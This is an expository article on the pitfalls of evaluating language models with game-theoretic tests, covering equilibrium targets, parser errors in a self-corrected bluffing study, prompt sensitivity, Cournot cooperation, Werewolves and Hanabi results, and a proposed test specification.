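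Goeree and Louis tested the idea with people in five versions of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. Nash equilibrium, quantal response and another standard theory each predicted that behaviour would be the same in all five. But people's choices differed significantly between versions, their beliefs varied, and those beliefs didn't match what others did. The results fitted M equilibrium, though a theory that allows a set of outcomes fits data more easily. *S Equilibrium* (2023) argues that the sets can be unrealistically large even in simple games. Goeree and Louis prove that the sets shrink quickly as the number of players or options grows.

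An evaluator would also have to check that the first condition holds for AI co-players. A program that follows a rigid convention may choose a bad option every time, as self-play agents do when paired with a partner from another training run.

### Do buyers and regulators need one number?

A buyer has to choose one product and a regulator has to approve or reject it, so both could reasonably complain that a table of ranges leaves them to do the evaluator's job. Smith and colleagues kept Elo as their main measure because it is simple, widely used and easy to interpret, but they acknowledged that it is sensitive to noise and published other rankings beside it.

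But buyers can each make a single decision without all using the same score. A buyer should choose A if its partners mostly use A and B if they mostly use B, so no single ranking is right for every buyer. If the evaluator publishes a separate score for each partner type, each buyer can average them with its own weights. A buyer given only a published average couldn't do this, because it can't recover the separate scores from that average.

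A regulator can set a minimum for each type of partner. If an agent must earn at least 1 with every partner in the table, C passes and the other two fail. The regulator still has to defend the minimum and the list of partners, but outsiders can see and debate both.

The complaint is stronger when buyers know nothing about their partners, or when sellers choose which result to advertise. The seller of A, for example, could truthfully claim a score of 4. A standard headline score would prevent this if the evaluator fixes the mix of partners in advance and states the range of mixes for which the recommendation holds. A label for C could read, "C scores 2.5 when partners are split equally between A and B. It is the best choice if between a quarter and two thirds of partners use A and the rest use B."

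## How far can game-theoretic tests of language models be trusted?

A language model can play any game that an evaluator can describe in words, without being trained for it. This makes such tests easy to run, but their results also depend on the wording of the prompt and on the software that reads the answers.

In a typical test, the prompt gives the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far. The model replies in text, one program extracts the move, and another calculates the payoffs and writes the next prompt. The evaluator then scores the model by how often it won, how much it earned, or how far its choices were from an equilibrium.

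Earlier work used familiar games. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes GTBench, a 2024 benchmark with ten board, card, negotiation and auction games. Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play repeated two-by-two games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a version of Bach or Stravinsky. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) presents a newer collection of 22 games, many with more than two players and open discussion.

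Scoring by wins and scoring by payoff can favour different models. In one SocialGym game, two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens. If one refuses the other's offer, both get nothing. The player with more tokens after ten rounds wins. A player who accepts an offer of four tokens gains four but falls two behind. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers below half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. Accepting a low offer is a mistake for a player trying to beat the opponent, but may be sensible for one trying to collect tokens.

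### When distance from equilibrium penalises a good choice

Suppose a model plays Row in Bach or Stravinsky with a co-player that always goes to Stravinsky. The evaluator scores the model by how far its rate of going to Bach is from 60%, which is Row's rate in the mixed equilibrium.

| Model's behaviour | Distance from target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bach 60% of the time | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always Bach | 0.4 | 0 |
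| Always Stravinsky | 0.6 | 2 |

The best response to this co-player gets the worst score. If the evaluator had chosen the Stravinsky equilibrium as the target, the same behaviour would have received a perfect score. Measuring the deviation gain against the actual co-player avoids this problem. The gain is 0 for "always Stravinsky", 1.2 for playing Bach 60% of the time, and 2 for "always Bach".

Repeated games cause a similar problem. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma know that round 15 is the last, reasoning backwards from that round leads them to defect throughout. But suppose each round has a probability $\delta$ of being followed by another, and the co-player plays grim, which never forgives a defection. With the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

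$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ge 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 1/2. Two models that cooperate for 15 rounds earn 45 each, and two that defect earn 15 each. A score based on distance from mutual defection, the single-round equilibrium, nevertheless gives the cooperating pair the worst possible mark.

Some evaluators instead fit a "rationality" number, $\lambda$, which is 1 divided by the temperature in the logit formula. They choose the $\lambda$ that makes the model's choices most probable, with zero meaning random choice. The fitted $\lambda$ depends on the payoff units, since doubling every payoff halves $\lambda$. Because $\lambda$ can't be negative, a model that consistently picks the option with the lower calculated payoff gets zero, as if it chose at random.

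### A study that corrected itself

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined a study they had first released in March 2026. In that study, seven language models played 1,855 games. Four types of game were meant to measure how well the models reason about others, and an auction served as a comparison. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to withdraw many of the results after checking them against the raw transcripts.

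One error was in the equilibrium target for a bluffing game. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which of the other player's claims to challenge. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and each player earns 1 if they tie. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 and the honest player gains 2.

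If a claim is a bluff with probability $p$, challenging it earns $4p-2(1-p)$ on average, which is zero when $p=1/3$. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 at random, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 at random, and everyone else is honest. A third of the claims at each level from 3 to 6 are then bluffs, so challenging gains nothing on average. Players with a 1, 2 or 3 bluff two thirds of the time overall. The first release gave this rate as 34% because its calculation used different payoffs from the game's. The researchers don't claim the new equilibrium is the only one, and there may be others with different bluffing rates, as there are in Kuhn poker.

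A second error came from the parser. The researchers had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), including any hidden reasoning. Some models used up the limit before answering and returned nothing. The parser then filled in a move without any warning:

| Game | Move recorded for an empty answer | Share of Kimi K2's moves affected |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | Claim 1, challenge claims of 5 or more | 99.5% |
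| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% |
| Auction | The equilibrium bid | 88.8%, including other unusable answers |

Most of the well-timed defections that the first release credited to Kimi K2, a reasoning model, were empty answers. In the auction, a model that failed to answer appeared to bid perfectly. The same fault affected 86% of GPT-5-mini's moves in the bluffing game. It also distorted the ratings of models that did answer, because they gained points by beating opponents that hadn't answered.

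The two errors happened to reinforce each other. The first release reported that bluffing had converged to within 4% of the target. The recorded rate in the last two rounds was 34.4%, but this included moves filled in by the parser, which were never bluffs and so lowered the rate. Among real answers, the rate was 51.5%, well above the old target and below the new one.

A third error arose in the analysis. The researchers had rewritten the prompt in two plainer versions and reported that bluffing stopped completely. In fact, their software had looked for the data in a field that the new versions didn't record, found nothing, and reported zero. The corrected rates, for players with a 1, 2 or 3, are very different:

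| Model | Original prompt | Formal version | Minimal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |

An evaluator using the original prompt would conclude that GPT-4o-mini hardly ever bluffs, while one using either of the other two prompts would conclude that it bluffs slightly more than Claude Haiku. Each figure comes from only ten games between copies of the same model, but the change for GPT-4o-mini is far larger than the margin of error. The cause is less clear, because only the original prompt used the word "bluff" and the other two also showed the range of allowed claims more prominently.

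### What survived the corrections

The models did differ in how often they bluffed. Among the five with enough real answers, the rate ranged from 11% for GPT-4o-mini to 73% for Claude Haiku. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also remained high, at 89% to 95% of real answers throughout the game. The first release had compared this with constant defection, the equilibrium when players know which round is last. But the prompt didn't state the number of rounds, so Pechon-Elkins and Chun dropped the comparison.

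There was little evidence that the models were following an equilibrium. A single bluffing rate for each model, whatever number it had received, predicted choices in games held back from the analysis at least as well as every equilibrium-based prediction tried. A flat rate of two thirds did about as well for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, but only because those models happened to bluff at close to that rate.

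Claude Haiku shows why a matching average isn't enough. Its overall rate of 73% is only 7 percentage points from the equilibrium rate, but its choices for each number are much further from equilibrium.

| Private number | Equilibrium bluffing rate | Claude Haiku's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 82% |
| 3 | 0% | 88% |

The fitted $\lambda$ was no more informative. GPT-4o-mini had the highest value in the bluffing game, but the formula used to fit it still contained the payoffs from the first release. In the prisoner's dilemma, $\lambda$ was zero for all six models with usable data, which would imply random choice, yet they cooperated at least 85% of the time. The value was probably zero because the formula favoured defection in most rounds.

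The main result of the first release was that models better at judging a partner's confidence tended to do worse in the bluffing game (a correlation of −0.95). Only four models had enough real answers in both games to be included, and with so few, even a perfect correlation wouldn't have been statistically significant in the test used. The claim was therefore withdrawn, without concluding that it was false.

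### Cooperation where the equilibrium predicts competition

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report that language models often cooperate instead of playing the Nash equilibrium. They tested Gemini Pro in two games. In the resource-allocation game, players bid for shares of a fixed resource. In the Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and each firm's output makes production less profitable for all of them. With two firms, a firm that produces $x$ while the other produces $y$ earns

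$$u(x,y)=x(15-x-y).$$

The best response to $y$ is $(15-y)/2$, so in equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25. If each produces 3.75, each earns 28.1, but either could then earn 31.6 by switching alone to 5.625. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each has an incentive to deviate from an outcome that is better for both than the equilibrium.

Two copies of the model each started by producing 5. In round two, one cut its production to 4. The other followed, and by round five both produced 3.75. When the experimenters made one copy raise its output to 5.625, the other went up to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back. Cooperation faded near the end of the game, when one copy produced 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in the last round. Yao and colleagues identify 5.25 as its exact best response.

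The prompts strongly influenced the agents' choices. When told to maximise their payoff in the current round only, the agents went to the equilibrium. When told to maximise their total over several rounds, without further guidance, they changed their choices slowly and the result depended on their first moves. They cooperated steadily when the prompt also explained that the game wasn't zero-sum. The prompt printed for the resource game also included advice to bid well below the Nash equilibrium as a signal, match an opponent that bid low, and punish one that took advantage. The agent cited the prompt's "Key Insight" in its written reasoning. The experiment shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but it isn't good evidence that the model would choose one unprompted.

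### Mistake, different goal, or belief?

A model that produces 4 when its rival produces 5 earns 24 instead of 25. It may have miscalculated, or it may have read its goal as raising the total payoff or treating both firms equally. It may also believe that its rival will cut production too, so that giving up 1 point now could earn it about 3 more in each later round.

Yao and colleagues favour an explanation based on fairness. They describe each agent as maximising its own payoff plus a weight $\theta$ times the others' payoffs, minus a penalty for producing different amounts. The choice of 4 against 5 then corresponds to a $\theta$ of 0.4. But a selfish agent that expected its rival to follow could make the same choice, so we can't infer the motive from the fitted weight. The switch back to a best response in the last round fits self-interest better, since concern for the other firm's payoff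 should still matter when no rounds remain.

They also found that with more than two agents, cooperation broke down if each saw only the total of the others' choices. They consider this partly irrational, because the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff. But an agent needs more information to cooperate. The agents weren't told how many others there were, so they couldn't work out an equal share or tell whether one rival had stopped cooperating.

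An evaluator could separate the explanations with a single-round test in which the prompt states the rival's production, which is already fixed. The model would then have nothing to predict and no later rounds to influence, and the explanations would imply different choices.

| What the model is trying to do | Rival fixed at 3.75 | Rival fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own payoff | 5.625 | 5 |
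| Maximise the total payoff | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Produce the same as its rival | 3.75 | 5 |

If the model chooses 5.625 and 5 here but cooperates in the repeated game, its cooperation probably depends on what it expects its rival to do later. If its choices fit none of the rows, the evaluator can ask it to calculate a few payoffs to check whether it understands the rules.

An evaluator can study a model's beliefs directly by asking it before each move what it expects its rival to do, as Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube did in the prisoner's dilemma. Being asked may make the model think harder about its rival, so the evaluator should also run some games without the question and check whether the model's choices change.

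### How the opponent changes the score

In SocialGym's version of Werewolves, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them and vote them out. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves when other models played the villagers, but only 37% when it also played the villagers. The tournament schedule implies that the first figure comes from 27 games, and the second comes from 60, so the 52-percentage-point gap is too large to be explained by chance.

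The villagers probably explain most of the gap. When GPT-5-mini played a villager, 77% of its daytime votes went to a werewolf. Random voting would have scored 43%, and the smallest model scored only 16%. Seven of the tournament's ten models were fairly small, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Both win rates are correct, but each depends on the villagers' skill as well as the werewolves'.

Elo ratings handle this better because they account for the strength of the opponents. He and colleagues recalculated each model's overall rating separately against the top, middle and bottom of the field, and the ratings changed by only 8 points on average. This supports the overall ranking within that group of models, but the ranking doesn't hold in every game. The model in last place overall came first in three games, including one about smuggling and bribery.

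The results also depend on whether players can talk. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without it. To check whether the villagers did worse only because they had lost a chance to think, He and colleagues replaced the discussion with private reasoning. The villagers then won only 22% of games, so their success had depended on what players told one another.

### Mixed teams in Hanabi

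Self-play agents trained for Hanabi scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners and as little as 2.5 with agents they had not trained with. Language models' scores may not drop as sharply with unfamiliar partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) formed teams of two to five players with one copy of Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. In five-player teams, replacing one o4-mini with Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points.

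One possible reason is that these models didn't learn Hanabi by practising with copies of themselves, so they had less opportunity to develop private codes. Their scores also had less room to fall, because even the better team scored far below the specialised agents. An intermediate score doesn't rule out misunderstandings, since the stronger player's good moves could have made up for them. Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models this way and call the evidence preliminary. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT 5.2 adopted incompatible roles in the bridge-crossing game, which is a reason not to generalise from the Hanabi result.

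The setup of the test can matter as much as the partner. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 6 in two-player Hanabi on an earlier benchmark, but 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt. They also compared a prompt that listed what each player could deduce about the cards with one that left the model to keep its own notes. Without the list, o4-mini lost about 3.7 points and o3 only 1.2. A comparison of the two models therefore depends partly on how many of these deductions the evaluator supplies.

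The models in these studies date from 2024 to early 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about newer systems. The sources of error apply to models of any age, although a tight limit on answer length is especially risky for models that reason at length before answering.

### What a test should specify

An evaluator can avoid many of these problems by settling a few details before the test and publishing them with the results. Here is a possible specification for the two-firm Cournot game.

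| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium target | 5 each in a single round. In the repeated game below, both 5 each and 3.75 each are possible equilibrium outcomes, so report which one the players reach. |
| Horizon | After every round, the game continues with probability 90%. The prompt states this. |
| Co-players | A copy of the model, two other named models, and a program that always produces 5. |
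| Beliefs | In half the games, the model states how much it expects its rival to produce before each move. |
| Prompts and answers | Publish at least two wordings of the prompt. Report unusable answers separately and never replace them with a move. |

The 90% chance of another round matters because 3.75 each can be an equilibrium outcome only if the firms care enough about later rounds. If each firm threatens to return to 5 permanently after a violation, that chance has to be at least 53%.

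Stated beliefs also let the evaluator divide a loss into two parts. Suppose the model expects its rival to produce $b$, the rival actually produces $y$, and the model chooses $x$. With $BR$ for the best response, the model's loss compared with the best possible choice is

$$\underbrace{u(BR(y),y)-u(BR(b),y)}_{\text{from the wrong belief}}+\underbrace{u(BR(b),y)-u(x,y)}_{\text{from not acting on the belief}}.$$

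For example, suppose a model expects its rival to produce 3.75 and produces 3.75 itself, but the rival produces 5. The best response to the rival's actual output would have earned 25, and the best response to the model's belief would have earned 24.6. The model's actual choice earned 23.4. The false belief therefore accounts for about 0.4 of the loss, and the choice not to exploit a rival it expected to cooperate accounts for about 1.2. This calculation works for a single round, or with a rival that never reacts. If the rival does react, the evaluator also has to estimate how each choice affects later rounds, because accepting a loss now may lead to cooperation later.
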